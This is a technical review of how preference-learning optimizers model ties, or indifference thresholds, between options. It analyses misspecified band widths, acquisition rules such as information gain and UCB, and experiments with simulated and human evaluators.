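No one appears to have independently replicated these benchmarks. The nearest earlier simulation is in McCourt and Dewancker's *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork* (2019), which combined a Gaussian process with the Rao-Kupper model and compared each new option with the best one so far. Their simulated evaluator had no noise and declared a tie whenever two values differed by no more than a set tolerance, which they varied from 0.00001 to 1.

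Over 20 runs on one test function, the search stalled when the tolerance was large but kept improving when it was below 0.1. The smallest tolerance was not consistently the best. The function has its own scale, so this 0.1 is not comparable with the γ of 0.1 above. The model's θ was fixed at 1.1, which gives equal options only a 5% chance of a tie. The experiment suggests that a narrow band does little harm to a model that allows ties, but it did not include a model that doesn't allow them.

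McCourt and Dewancker also asked people to choose colours for an abstract picture, but collected only comments, with no measured results. One participant admitted to choosing pictures to steer the system towards better images later, instead of picking the more attractive one. A model of perceptual thresholds would not account for such answers.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an optimizer uses its questions less efficiently when it leaves out ties, and their algorithm also learns a threshold. Erarslan and colleagues did not compare their method with this earlier one, because the earlier one needs to choose its options freely. Their benchmarks therefore don't show whether their way of modelling ties is better than another.

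The closest comparison involving human participants is in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* by Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026). They asked 360 people to help an optimizer improve either text summaries or the colours of photographs, using one of six interfaces. Two of the interfaces, each used by 60 people, differed mainly in whether people could give several options the same rank.

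Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups in decision time, number of rounds, optimization progress or satisfaction. On a 100-point satisfaction scale, people who had to rank strictly scored 1.7 points lower for text and 2.7 points lower for photographs. The standard errors were close to 4, so the study cannot rule out a disadvantage of about 10 points.

It also provides little evidence about modelling the band. The optimizer was a version of EUBO, which cannot represent ties, so the researchers discarded them. People who had to rank strictly could still answer "I don't know", and in the text task they did so significantly more often than people who could report ties. Some of them probably used that answer for options they could not tell apart. If so, neither group was truly forced to choose, and the optimizer used no information from either group's ties.

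Ties can be as common among real evaluators as in the simulations. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. Among pairs of models that won about equally often when ties were excluded, the median tie rate was 21%, the same as the expected rate on Branin and Ackley at γ = 0.04. But these votes come from many people with different tastes, so they don't show how often any one person would declare a tie.

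Testing the band on people would be much cheaper with photographs than with extrusion. The same participants could adjust similar photographs in two sessions, one with γ learned and one with γ fixed at zero and the ties split. They could then compare the two final images without knowing which session had produced each. Much of the software already exists, because Ou and colleagues have released their interfaces and optimizers.

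## What if the band is modelled but has the wrong width or shape?

The simulated evaluators in those benchmarks followed the rule the model assumed, and the model could learn their threshold. Elsewhere the width is often a guess. Chen and colleagues fix θ at 3, and Bıyık and colleagues fix δ at 1 in most of their simulations. Even a learned γ is uncertain if it is estimated from three ties. Real evaluators may not have a band of constant width.

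### A band of the wrong width

Take the evaluator with γ = σ = 0.04 again, and two options whose utilities differ by 0.04. This person calls the better option better in 50% of answers, worse in 8%, and "same" in the other 42%. Suppose an analyst has unlimited answers and knows σ, but fixes γ at the wrong value. The fit then chooses the Δ that maximizes:

0.50 log P(x better) + 0.42 log P(same) + 0.08 log P(x worse)

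With the wrong γ, no Δ reproduces all three shares, so the fitted Δ can only approximate them. It is 0.031 at half the true width and 0.065 at double. A narrow band makes ties improbable unless the options are close, which lowers the fitted difference, while a wide band makes stated preferences improbable unless the options are far apart, which raises it.

| True Δ | Learned with γ = 0.02 | Learned with γ = 0.08 |
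|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 0.04 | 0.031 | 0.065 |
| 0.08 | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| 0.12 | 0.102 | 0.159 |

For nearly equal options, the narrow band multiplies the learned difference by 0.77 and the wide one by 1.76. For options far apart, the error approaches the assumed γ minus the true γ, which is −0.02 for the narrow band and +0.04 for the wide one. Almost nobody calls the better option worse at that distance, so the share of "better" answers determines the fit, and that share depends only on Δ − γ. The Rao-Kupper model behaves the same way. If equal options in a dataset tied 20% of the time, θ would be 1.5, and fixing it at 3 would increase the learned differences by up to log 3 − log 1.5 = 0.69.

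A wrong width mostly rescales the utility function, so options that evaluators compared directly keep their order. But small and large differences change by different proportions, so options linked through a chain of comparisons can end up in the wrong order, as they did with coin flips. Suppose C is 0.08 above A in a single step. With the double-width band, any option more than about 0.07 above A in two equal steps would rank above C. With the half-width band, it would have to be more than about 0.083 above A to rank above C.

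These mistakes reduce utility by at most 0.01, a quarter of the evaluator's threshold. Larger losses require a more lopsided set of comparisons. For example, with the double-width band, an option 0.4 above A in one step is estimated to be 0.44 above it. An option linked to A by a long chain of tiny steps could then be ranked higher, even if its true utility is little more than 0.25 above A's.

An analyst can often detect a wrong width from the tie rate. In the example with a true difference of 0.04, the half-width fit predicts 24% ties and the double-width fit predicts 60%, but the evaluator reports a tie 42% of the time. When γ is free to vary, this mismatch moves it towards the right value.

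### Tests with the wrong noise

Erarslan and colleagues tested how wrong assumptions about noise affect their extruder algorithm. They repeated all seven benchmarks with the model's σ fixed at a quarter of its default value and then at four times the default, while still learning γ. The averages below are of regret after 30 steps.

| Function | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.04 | σ = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
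| Six-hump | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Bohachevsky | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Bukin6 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Cross-Tray | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.146 |
| Ackley | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.115 |

No difference from the default is statistically significant (smallest p = 0.245). The largest is on Ackley, where moving in either direction from the default raised regret by about a fifth, still much less than the 0.070 increase from ignoring the band on the same function.

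They explain the stability partly by the learned γ, which can adapt to a wrong σ. The answers depend only on the ratios between the utilities, γ and σ, so a fit can compensate for a σ four times too large by making γ and all the utilities four times larger. Only the prior limits this rescaling. The experiment is therefore mainly a test of the prior, and a model with γ fixed at a wrong value would be less able to compensate.

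In a second test, Erarslan and colleagues made the simulated evaluators noisier without changing the algorithm. On Branin, the area under the method's curve of regret against noise was 42% smaller than EUBO's and 37% smaller than POP-BO's. They conclude that the learned band makes the method less sensitive to noise, but these results don't clearly show this. At the default noise level, the method's regret on Branin was already 41% below EUBO's and 33% below POP-BO's, so it kept roughly the same proportional lead as noise increased.

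They also replaced the normal noise with Gumbel noise. Ordinal accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than in the main experiment, but regret rose by less than 0.01 on every function. On all seven functions, regret stayed below that of qEUBO, a version of EUBO that relies on random sampling. This is a mild test of the noise's shape, since normal and Gumbel noise lead to very similar answers.

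No published study appears to fix γ at a wrong non-zero value and measure the quality of the final solution. The closest is an extra experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, with 100 simulated users whose thresholds ranged from 0 to 2. Users at those extremes would report a tie between equally good robot movements 0% and 76% of the time, respectively. The algorithm learned faster when it knew each user's threshold than when it had to infer it, but even with unknown thresholds it learned faster than from forced choices. The experiment measured how quickly the learned weights aligned with the true ones, not how good the robot's final movement would be. Still, it suggests that when the width is uncertain, estimating it is better than removing the tie option.

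*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) varies the evaluator's threshold in a related method, which learns from rankings with gaps between levels. Simulated decision-makers put two alternatives on the same level if their utilities differed by less than the threshold, and the method represented each level by the average of its members' features. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.10, one ranking score fell by about a fifth for two algorithms, from 0.418 to 0.335 and from 0.354 to 0.285, although only about 37% of the sessions at the highest threshold contained a tie. The paper nevertheless concludes that ties do no meaningful harm.

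### Thresholds that depend on the level or the person

Weber's law suggests that the threshold might grow with the utilities themselves. Suppose an evaluator notices a difference only if the better option's utility is at least 20% higher. Then x beats y when u(x) > 1.2 u(y), or equivalently when:

log u(x) > log u(y) + 0.18

Suppose evaluators can tell two options apart only when the ratio of their utilities exceeds a fixed threshold. This is Luce's rule with a constant threshold, applied to log u. A model with a constant band can therefore fit the answers perfectly, but it learns log u instead of u. The order of the options and the best option stay the same, but the spacing between options changes, and so does any regret computed on the learned scale.

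As with Weber's and Fechner's laws, this works only if perception is equally noisy everywhere on the new scale. If the threshold grows with utility but the noise does not, a single fitted γ will be too wide for poor options and too narrow for good ones. The model will then underestimate the differences among the best options, which matter most for the final choice.

Thresholds also differ between people. Suppose two evaluators have the same utilities and σ = 0.04, but thresholds of 0.02 and 0.06. If they compare the same pairs equally often and the analyst assumes a shared threshold of γ = 0.04, the errors nearly cancel, and the estimate of a true utility difference of 0.04 is 0.039. If they compare different pairs, the errors don't cancel, and the estimate of the same difference is 0.049 from the first evaluator's answers and 0.030 from the second's.

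Using the same γ for everyone can change the recommendation. Suppose B is 0.04 above A and C is 0.03 above A. If the less sensitive evaluator compares B with A and the more sensitive one compares C with A, B's estimated lead is 0.030 and C's is 0.037, so the analyst would choose C. Giving each person a separate γ removes the problem if each gives enough answers to estimate it. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* uses an intermediate approach, estimating how thresholds are distributed across people.

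### A lopsided band

Real evaluators may favour the first or the second option they try. The models so far leave this out, because they assume that swapping two options only swaps the probabilities of "better" and "worse". *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption one of its axioms for models of choice. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana allow for an order preference when an undecided observer has to guess, but it can also affect evaluators who are free to answer "same".

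Suppose an evaluator with γ = σ = 0.04 perceives whichever option comes second as 0.02 better than it is. If two options are equally good, the evaluator prefers the second 36% of the time, prefers the first 14% of the time and reports a tie 49% of the time. An unbiased evaluator would answer at the same rates if the second option were 0.02 better, so showing a pair in only one order cannot reveal the bias. If both orders are shown equally often, the bias nearly cancels, and a true difference of 0.04 is estimated as 0.039.

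The extruder operators could not do this with fresh batches, because the newer batch always came second. If an operator favoured the newer batch by 0.01 each time, then over 29 comparisons the last batch would gain a false lead of 0.29 over the first if nothing else linked the two. The Gaussian process prior does link batches with similar settings, so a steadily growing lead would contradict it when the algorithm returns to settings close to those of an earlier batch.

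Erarslan and colleagues say their model would need extending to include effects of presentation order. The extension could be a single constant added to every perceived difference, and the returns to earlier settings would help to estimate that constant. Operators could also have tasted the first 15 batches in either order, because those were reheated samples.

### Options that differ in kind

Differences are also easier to notice between similar options. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969) in which prison inmates judged which of two rectangles was larger. Two rectangles in the experiment had equal areas but different shapes, and a third was slightly larger. Participants correctly picked the third 85% of the time when it was paired with the rectangle of similar shape, but 67% of the time when it was paired with the other, although the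 difference in area was the same.

Thurstone's model with a single σ cannot fit these answers. The 85% implies a difference of 1.04 standard deviations and the 67% implies 0.44. The model therefore puts the rectangle with the different shape 0.60 above the equally large one and predicts that people will choose it 72% of the time, but they chose each of them half the time. An algorithm with no direct comparison of those two would conclude that the differently shaped one was larger, just because its shape made it harder to judge.

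He and Natenzon study a model that divides the utility difference by a measure of how different the options are:

P(x beats y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y) )

F is an increasing curve such as Φ, and d is a distance between options. Choice probabilities fit this formula exactly when they satisfy a condition called moderate transitivity. If x beats y 60% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, x must beat z more than 60% of the time. Thurstone's model with constant noise requires x to beat z more than 80% of the time. People often violate this stricter requirement. In one study of 21 students, a lottery won 95% of its comparisons with a similar but inferior lottery, but only 78% against a different kind of lottery that the students liked about as much as the inferior one.

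Thurstone's model can account for this by letting the errors for similar options be correlated, so that they partly cancel. If the errors for the two dissimilar rectangles are independent, a correlation of 0.82 between the errors for the similar pair reproduces both percentages.

The formula covers forced choices but does not specify how the band changes. If noise grows with dissimilarity while γ stays at 0.04, equally good options tie less often when they are dissimilar. With the rectangles' noise ratio of 2.4, the tie rate would fall from 52% to 24%. That seems unlikely for evaluators who answer "same" because they cannot weigh one advantage against another. For them, the band has to widen faster than the noise. An experimenter could check this by comparing tie rates for similar and dissimilar pairs in which people choose each option equally often when forced to pick.

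The threshold may also apply to individual features rather than to total utility. Cousins and colleagues draw on interviews about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Some people considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient. Their model first simplifies each feature and then combines the results, and it predicts people's kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models.

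Suppose one option is better by 0.03 on each of four features, and the evaluator ignores any difference below 0.04 on a single feature. The evaluator then answers "same" although the total difference is 0.12. A model with a band on total utility and γ = σ = 0.04 gives that answer a probability of 8%. The same evaluator would notice a difference of 0.05 on one feature. Fitting a single band to such answers would make many small advantages look worth less than one moderate advantage, and changing γ could not correct that.

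### What does "same" mean?

A "same" answer may have nothing to do with a threshold. Erarslan and colleagues told the extruder operators to answer "same" if they could not distinguish two batches or considered them equally good. The recorded answers don't show whether an operator failed to perceive a difference, judged the batches equally good, or saw clearly that they were bad in different ways.

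An old example helps to tell these apart. He and Natenzon trace it to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and the statistician L. J. Savage. A child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and the child still cannot choose between it and the pony. Yet the child immediately prefers the bicycle with the bell to the one without.

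Luce's rule can fit these answers, even though they look like evidence that the bicycle and the pony are hard to compare. The answers have the same pattern as the earlier ones about A, B and C, with the pony in place of B. In the fit, the bell is worth more than one threshold.

A third bicycle, with a bell and a basket, would test whether a constant band fits the child's answers. Suppose the child clearly prefers it to the bicycle with only a bell, but still cannot choose between it and the pony. The third bicycle is then more than two thresholds above the plain one, so the pony cannot be within one threshold of both. If the child makes no errors, no utility function with a constant band fits these answers. If the answers are noisy, the experimenter would have to repeat the questions, but an option that ties with everything along a series of noticeable improvements is still probably hard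 to compare rather than close in utility.

Inattention can produce ties between options that are far apart in utility. When γ = σ = 0.04, the model gives a tie between two options 0.2 apart a probability of only 0.2%. If the evaluator is distracted in 5% of comparisons and answers "same" in those cases, a fit with the correct γ and σ estimates the difference as only about 0.13. A model can allow for this by including a small probability that the answer is unrelated to the options. The constant of 0.00001 that Erarslan and colleagues add to each probability is too small to do this.

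Food scientists check this more directly by serving people two identical samples. Many people still state a preference. This can be consistent with the threshold model, which predicts preferences in 48% of such pairs when γ = σ. But people may also state a preference because the question leads them to expect a difference, or because they want to be helpful. The band then partly measures their willingness to answer "same", and different instructions could change γ without changing what they taste.

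Identical samples would be easy to add to the extruder study, since an operator can divide one batch between two cups. The share of ties among these pairs estimates the tie rate for equal options, which determines γ/σ, and any preference for the second cup reveals an order effect. A few pairs would not give a precise estimate, since even with 5 ties in 10, the 95% confidence interval for γ/σ runs from about 0.3 to 1.9.

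### How much can a wrong model of the evaluator matter?

Robot-learning researchers have studied the broader question of what happens when an algorithm uses a wrong model of a person to infer that person's reward function, their term for a utility function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider people who demonstrate a task instead of comparing options. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model's predictions.

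Their first theorem shows that when the possible actions form a continuous range, then for any set of demonstrations and any permitted model error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes this person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so the divergence between the model and the person stays tiny but the inferred reward changes a lot. This construction does not carry over to comparisons with three possible answers, because a large change in the probability of a common answer also produces a large divergence.

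The second theorem guarantees that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the divergence, provided the log-probability of every action is sufficiently curved as a function of those parameters. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in a moon-landing game, where they modelled human play from ten people's demonstrations. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model approached that human model.

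For a single pair with a limited range of possible utility differences, the three-answer model meets this condition. In the example at the start, halving the band's width gives a divergence of 0.11 at the true difference and a squared error of 0.02, in units of the variance of the perceived difference. Doubling the width gives a divergence of 0.25 and a squared error of 0.20. The theorem does not extend directly to many options, because one comparison provides no information about the options it leaves out.

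Even with guarantees of this kind, a rough model may not be good enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that always assumes the person picks better actions more often, with the same amount of noise. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than differences between types of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and the algorithm infers that they value the nearby one more.

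The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines algorithms that make wrong assumptions about which options a person could choose from. A shopper who cannot properly evaluate the cheaper of two products may pick the one with flashy packaging, and an algorithm that does not account for this will infer that they like the packaging. In the most extreme case, the algorithm learns the opposite of what the person wants. The paper suggests that designers who are unsure should err in the less harmful direction.

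Neither underestimating nor overestimating the width of the band, γ, is clearly safer. When the true γ is 0.04 and two options truly differ in utility by 0.04, setting γ to 0.02 gives a learned difference of 0.031, and setting it to 0.06 gives 0.051. Too low a value favours options whose lead comes from one large difference, while too high a value favours those whose lead is the sum of several small ones, so the safer choice depends on which pairs the evaluator has compared.

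## Should the band also decide which comparison to ask for next?

When evaluators have time for only 30 batches, the choice of comparisons matters. An algorithm chooses the next comparison using a formula called an acquisition rule. Many of these rules use only the estimated utilities and their uncertainty. Erarslan and colleagues also use the probabilities of "better", "same" and "worse", so the band affects which settings the extruder operator tries next as well as how the algorithm interprets the answers.

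### Choosing a comparison by its expected information

Their rule scores each possible new setting x by how much the operator's answer should reveal about the highest utility that any setting can reach:

gain(x) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | maximum)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. It is 0 bits if one answer is certain, 1 bit if two are equally likely and the third is ruled out, and 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely. The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer when the operator compares x with the previous batch. The second is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the maximum were known. A comparison scores highly if its answer is hard to predict now but would be easier to predict once the maximum is known.

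Suppose γ = σ = 0.04 and the maximum has two equally likely values. The new batch is better than the previous one by 0.02 if the lower value is correct and by 0.06 if the higher value is correct. Averaging the answer probabilities over the two cases gives 50% for "better", 41% for "same" and 9% for "worse", with an entropy of 1.34 bits. If the maximum were known, the entropy would be 1.44 bits in the lower case and 1.12 in the higher, or 1.28 on average. The gain is the difference, about 0.064 bits. Most of the unpredictability comes from the operator's noise, which knowing the maximum would not remove.

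Because the maximum is unknown, the algorithm draws utility functions from the posterior, fits a Gumbel distribution to their maxima, draws 25,000 values from it and sorts them into 20 bins. For each bin, it draws 1,000 pairs of utilities for the new and previous settings and discards any pair in which either utility exceeds the bin's midpoint. It estimates the bin's answer probabilities from the remaining pairs. If both settings are almost certainly far below the maximum, the algorithm discards nothing, the two entropies are equal and the gain is zero. The rule therefore avoids comparisons that would only rank mediocre options.

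A separate optimizer tries 35 settings and keeps the one with the highest gain. A full step took about three minutes with two inputs and ten minutes with 12. That is slow for software, but the extruder operators have to wait between batches anyway.

### Which differences teach the most?

Erarslan and colleagues write that the gain approaches zero when the utility difference is much smaller or much larger than γ, so the algorithm prefers differences close to γ. Luce's noiseless rule illustrates why, since under it answers are hard to predict only for pairs near the edge of the band.

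Noise changes this. The table repeats the calculation above for other pairs of equally likely differences and shows the gain in bits. The two differences in each pair are 0.04 apart, and σ = 0.04.

| Possible differences | No band | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 or 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.031 |
| 0.02 or 0.06 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| 0.08 or 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| 0.18 or 0.22 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

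When γ = 0.1, the most informative pair is the one that straddles the threshold, as the authors say, but when γ = 0.04, it is the pair that straddles zero. Noise often pushes the perceived difference outside the narrow band where evaluators can't tell options apart, so their answers still indicate which option is better. By the same formulas, the most informative difference moves away from zero only when γ exceeds about 1.5σ. All three extruder operators had fitted γ/σ ratios below that, so favoring differences near γ probably had little effect in their sessions.

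The table also assumes that the difference is known to within 0.04, but early in a search the uncertainty is much larger. If the new option could be 0.3 better or 0.3 worse, the answer provides almost a full bit of information even with γ = 0.1, although the expected difference is zero. Comparing two nearly identical settings provides almost none, with or without a band, because their utilities are almost certainly close.

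A wrong estimate of γ can lead the algorithm to choose less informative pairs. If the true γ is 0.1 but the fitted value is zero, the algorithm favours pairs whose estimated utility difference straddles zero. These give 0.031 bits, while pairs near the threshold would give 0.056. The error should not last long, because equally good options tie 92% of the time when γ is 0.1, and a few ties would raise the estimate.

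### Why some indifference can help

In the simulations on Branin and Levy13, the learned-band method had lower average regret with evaluators who sometimes tied than with evaluators who never did, over a broad range of thresholds. This seems odd, since evaluators who tie notice less. Erarslan and colleagues attribute it to the method's tendency to choose comparisons with differences near γ, which they say helps the algorithm rule out large parts of the search space and propose better settings.

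That explanation does not work well at γ = σ, where the preference is absent. A simpler explanation is that three-way answers are more informative than forced choices when the band is narrow, as the earlier calculation showed. In the table above, the γ = 0.04 column is higher than the no-band column in every row. It is a quarter higher for nearly equal options and more than twice as high for differences around 0.1. An algorithm would benefit from this even if it chose its comparisons without using the band.

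At γ = 0.1, the paper's explanation is more plausible. Answers about nearly equal options are then only about half as useful as those from an evaluator with no band, so the algorithm has to compensate by finding larger differences. If it does, it loses nothing, since the best entry in both columns is 0.056.

With γ = 0.4 on Levy13, 94% of answers were ties and the method lost its advantage over the others. The advantage may also be smaller with real evaluators, whose ties can have causes other than a threshold.

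### The same model with other rules

To find out how much the acquisition rule matters, Erarslan and colleagues changed only that rule and kept the fitted model with its band and the three-way answers. They tried upper-confidence-bound selection (UCB), which picks the setting where estimated utility plus twice its standard deviation is highest. They also tried a consecutive version, which applies the same formula to the difference in utility between each candidate and the previous batch. The previous batch's estimated utility is the same for every candidate, so the two versions differ only in how they measure uncertainty.

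These are the averages over 30 runs of 30 steps, with γ = 0.04:

| Function | Measure | UCB | Consecutive UCB | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | Regret | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Branin | Ordinal accuracy | 54.1% | 65.3% | 90.2% |
| Six-hump | Regret | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Six-hump | Ordinal accuracy | 53.7% | 67.8% | 84.3% |
| Bohachevsky | Regret | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
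| Bohachevsky | Ordinal accuracy | 68.6% | 78.0% | 98.8% |

Information gain was clearly the better rule here, especially for learning the whole utility function. With UCB, the learned utility function ordered random pairs little better than guessing on Branin and Six-hump. The regret results are noisier, and on Six-hump the gap between information gain and consecutive UCB is less than two standard errors.

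The authors conclude that the band should influence the choice of comparisons as well as the fit. The experiment doesn't establish this, because UCB not only treats the band differently from information gain but also ignores what the answer would reveal. In the earlier benchmark, information gain with no band did at least as well as either version of UCB on all three functions, even though UCB had the band and better answers. The type of rule therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the band's contribution to the rule is unknown.

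A direct test, which the authors do not report, would be to fit the model with a band but set γ to zero when calculating the information gain. If regret stayed near 0.020 on Branin, the band would be useful mainly for interpreting answers. The test would also help explain why some indifference lowers regret.

UCB may also have been a weak baseline. In unexplored regions, the model's standard deviation can be as high as 3.2, so the uncertainty bonus can reach 6.3, more than six times the range of the true utilities. A smaller bonus might have worked better, but the experiments included only one bonus size.

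They also did not combine the band model with other kinds of rule. EUBO would be easy to test because it needs only the fitted utilities, and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) calls it widely used. EUBO without a band had already matched or beaten both versions of UCB on all three functions. The knowledge gradient, which looks one answer ahead, is another candidate. Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula for it in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* and found that it often outperformed existing rules on benchmark problems.

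### Choosing both options together

On the extruder, the algorithm can choose only one side of each comparison. The rule does not account for the fact that this choice also becomes the reference for the next comparison. A very informative but poor batch could therefore make the next comparison less useful.

If neither option is fixed in advance, an algorithm can choose both together. Nguyen and colleagues do this with multinomial predictive entropy search, which measures information about which option is best, whereas the extruder rule measures information about the maximum utility. The algorithm draws functions from the posterior to find 20 possible best options, then estimates how the probability of each answer, including a tie, would change if each of these options were the best. It then scores randomly generated sets of options and shows the evaluator the set with the highest information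 gain.

In a one-dimensional example, two kinds of pair scored highly, those in which both options had high estimated utilities and those that combined a promising option with one far from anything the evaluator had compared. A rule that picks the options separately can miss good pairs because it ignores how the options' utilities are correlated.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with two that choose one option at a time, expected improvement and dueling-Thompson sampling. The tests used three standard functions, 50,000 photographs in ten classes with an invented order of preference, and ratings of 100 kinds of sushi. Their method received a tie whenever the perceived difference was below the threshold, while the other two always received a strict preference. It still had lower regret in all five tests over ten repetitions. The other two also modelled the answers differently, so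 the tests do not separate the effect of choosing options jointly from that of modelling ties.

A smaller experiment used the joint rule with two models. One learned the threshold, while the other had no threshold and received a random preference in place of each tie. The model with a threshold had lower regret on all three standard functions, but there were only five repetitions. The threshold was 2, which makes equally good options tie 76% of the time, so about three quarters of the answers the other model received on such pairs were random substitutes for ties. As in the extruder simulations, part of the difference comes from the worse data given to the model without a threshold.

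### Easy questions for people

Robot-learning researchers reached a similar rule because their robots were asking questions that people could not answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but hardly anyone could tell those speeds apart.

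The problem comes from a popular rule called volume removal, which scores a two-option question as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the predicted answers. If a robot shows the same movement twice, each answer has a predicted probability of 0.5, so the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible. A question that divides people with different preferences into two equal groups, each certain of its answer, also scores 0.5. Information gain distinguishes the two, assigning 0 bits to the first question and 1 bit to the second.

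If users can answer "About Equal", identical movements no longer get the highest possible score, but they still come close. With the threshold that Bıyık and colleagues used in their simulations, δ = 1, identical movements have answer probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27% and score 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.67. The easy question still scores only 0.5. This may be why information gain kept a clear lead over volume removal when simulated users could answer "About Equal". Information gain learned faster in all four simulated tasks, with and without that answer.

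Simulations also compared learning from the "About Equal" answers with discarding them. Using these answers sped up learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, but made little difference in an abstract linear system. This supports the view that ties are informative. It does not show whether the threshold improved the choice of questions, because the rule for choosing them included the threshold in both cases.

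In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the final movement learned from those questions. The studies allowed only forced choices, so they show that the information-gain rule helps real people but not whether adding a band to it does.

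A robot can use the same measure to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. They prove that this is optimal under their definition of gain and cost. The designer still has to decide how many bits an evaluator's time is worth.

### A slider instead of "about equal"

If a third answer option helps, more options might help further. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people move a slider between two robot movements to show how much they preferred one. They compared this with a three-way choice between the two movements and "About Equal", using the same acquisition rules for both.

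In a driving simulation with ten features, the slider improved the alignment between learned and true weights after 20 questions chosen by information gain. Alignment, which is 1 when the weights match perfectly, rose from 0.77 to 0.86 according to the paper's text and from 0.79 to 0.90 according to its table of results. With "About Equal", the utility of the final movement was already 97% or 98% of the best possible, so the slider had little room to improve it.

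The simulated "About Equal" answers were also unusually uninformative, because users gave that answer whenever the slider would have been less than halfway to either end. With the noise in the main simulation, this makes γ about 7σ, so close options almost always tied. A narrower band would probably have reduced the slider's advantage.

Wilde and colleagues then asked people to train a Fetch robot to serve a drink by watching online videos of its movements. In the study that used information gain for both kinds of answer, 14 people answered ten questions of each kind. The researchers scored each learned model by the log-probability it gave to ten further slider answers. The average was −28.8 for models learned from the slider and −46.0 for models learned from "About Equal". With natural logarithms, giving all 21 slider positions equal probability would score about −30, so neither model predicted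 the exact positions well. The researchers acknowledge that their model of the noise in people's answers may be inaccurate.

Testing on slider answers might favour the slider. In the other study, with 18 people, the slider kept its lead when half of the test answers came from the three-way format. People still found "About Equal" easier, rating it 4.6 out of 5 on average against 3.6 for the slider in the first study described here, and 4.5 against 3.8 in the other.

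The slider did not lead to significantly better final movements in either study. When both formats used information gain, people rated the movements 4.5 with the slider and 4.2 with "About Equal". When both used random questions, the ratings were 3.6 and 3.9. Choosing the slider questions by information gain instead of at random raised the rating from 3.6 to 4.2, which was borderline statistically significant.

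## How close to the best option can an evaluator with a threshold lead?

An evaluator with γ = 0.04 and no noise answers "same" when comparing the best option with one that is 0.03 worse. An algorithm may still get closer than 0.04 to the best option using this person's answers, because it can compare both options with a third as well as with each other. If an evaluator is noisy, the algorithm can also repeat the question.

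### Ordering two options through a third

Under Luce's rule, the evaluator prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than γ. Suppose x has a utility of 0.50 and y has 0.51, and the evaluator answers "same" because the difference is too small. A third option, z, has a utility of 0.465. The evaluator prefers y to z, which are 0.045 apart, but answers "same" for x and z, which are 0.035 apart, so y must be better than x.

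An option at 0.545 would also work, because it beats x but not y. In general, the third option must lie in one of two windows, about one threshold below the pair or one threshold above it, each as wide as the difference between x and y. Here the windows run from 0.46 to 0.47 and from 0.54 to 0.55.

*Unit representation of semiorders I* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2021) defines the trace, the complete ranking that such comparisons produce. One option ranks at least as high as another if it beats everything the other beats and everything that beats it also beats the other. The trace is transitive even though indifference is not. Two options that the evaluator cannot tell apart remain tied if they compare the same way with every third option, even if their true utilities differ.

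When there are few options, the windows are often empty. If 28 other options have utilities spread at random between 0 and 1, there is about a 43% chance that at least one falls in either window. For the two best options the chance is only about 25%, because no option lies above them and only the lower window can contain one. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, point out the extreme case, in which all the options lie within one threshold of each other. Every answer is then "same", so the comparisons reveal nothing about the options' order.

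When settings vary continuously, as on the extruder, an algorithm can create the third option it needs. Suppose utility rises steadily by 1 along a path from a poor setting to y. The algorithm compares the path's midpoint with both x and y. If both beat it, the algorithm repeats this on the better half of the path, and if neither does, on the worse half. If x and y differ in utility by 0.01, it needs at most seven midpoints, or 14 comparisons, to find one that only the better option beats. A noiseless threshold therefore sets no lower limit on regret if some settings are noticeably worse than the best one.

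### How many repetitions settle a small difference?

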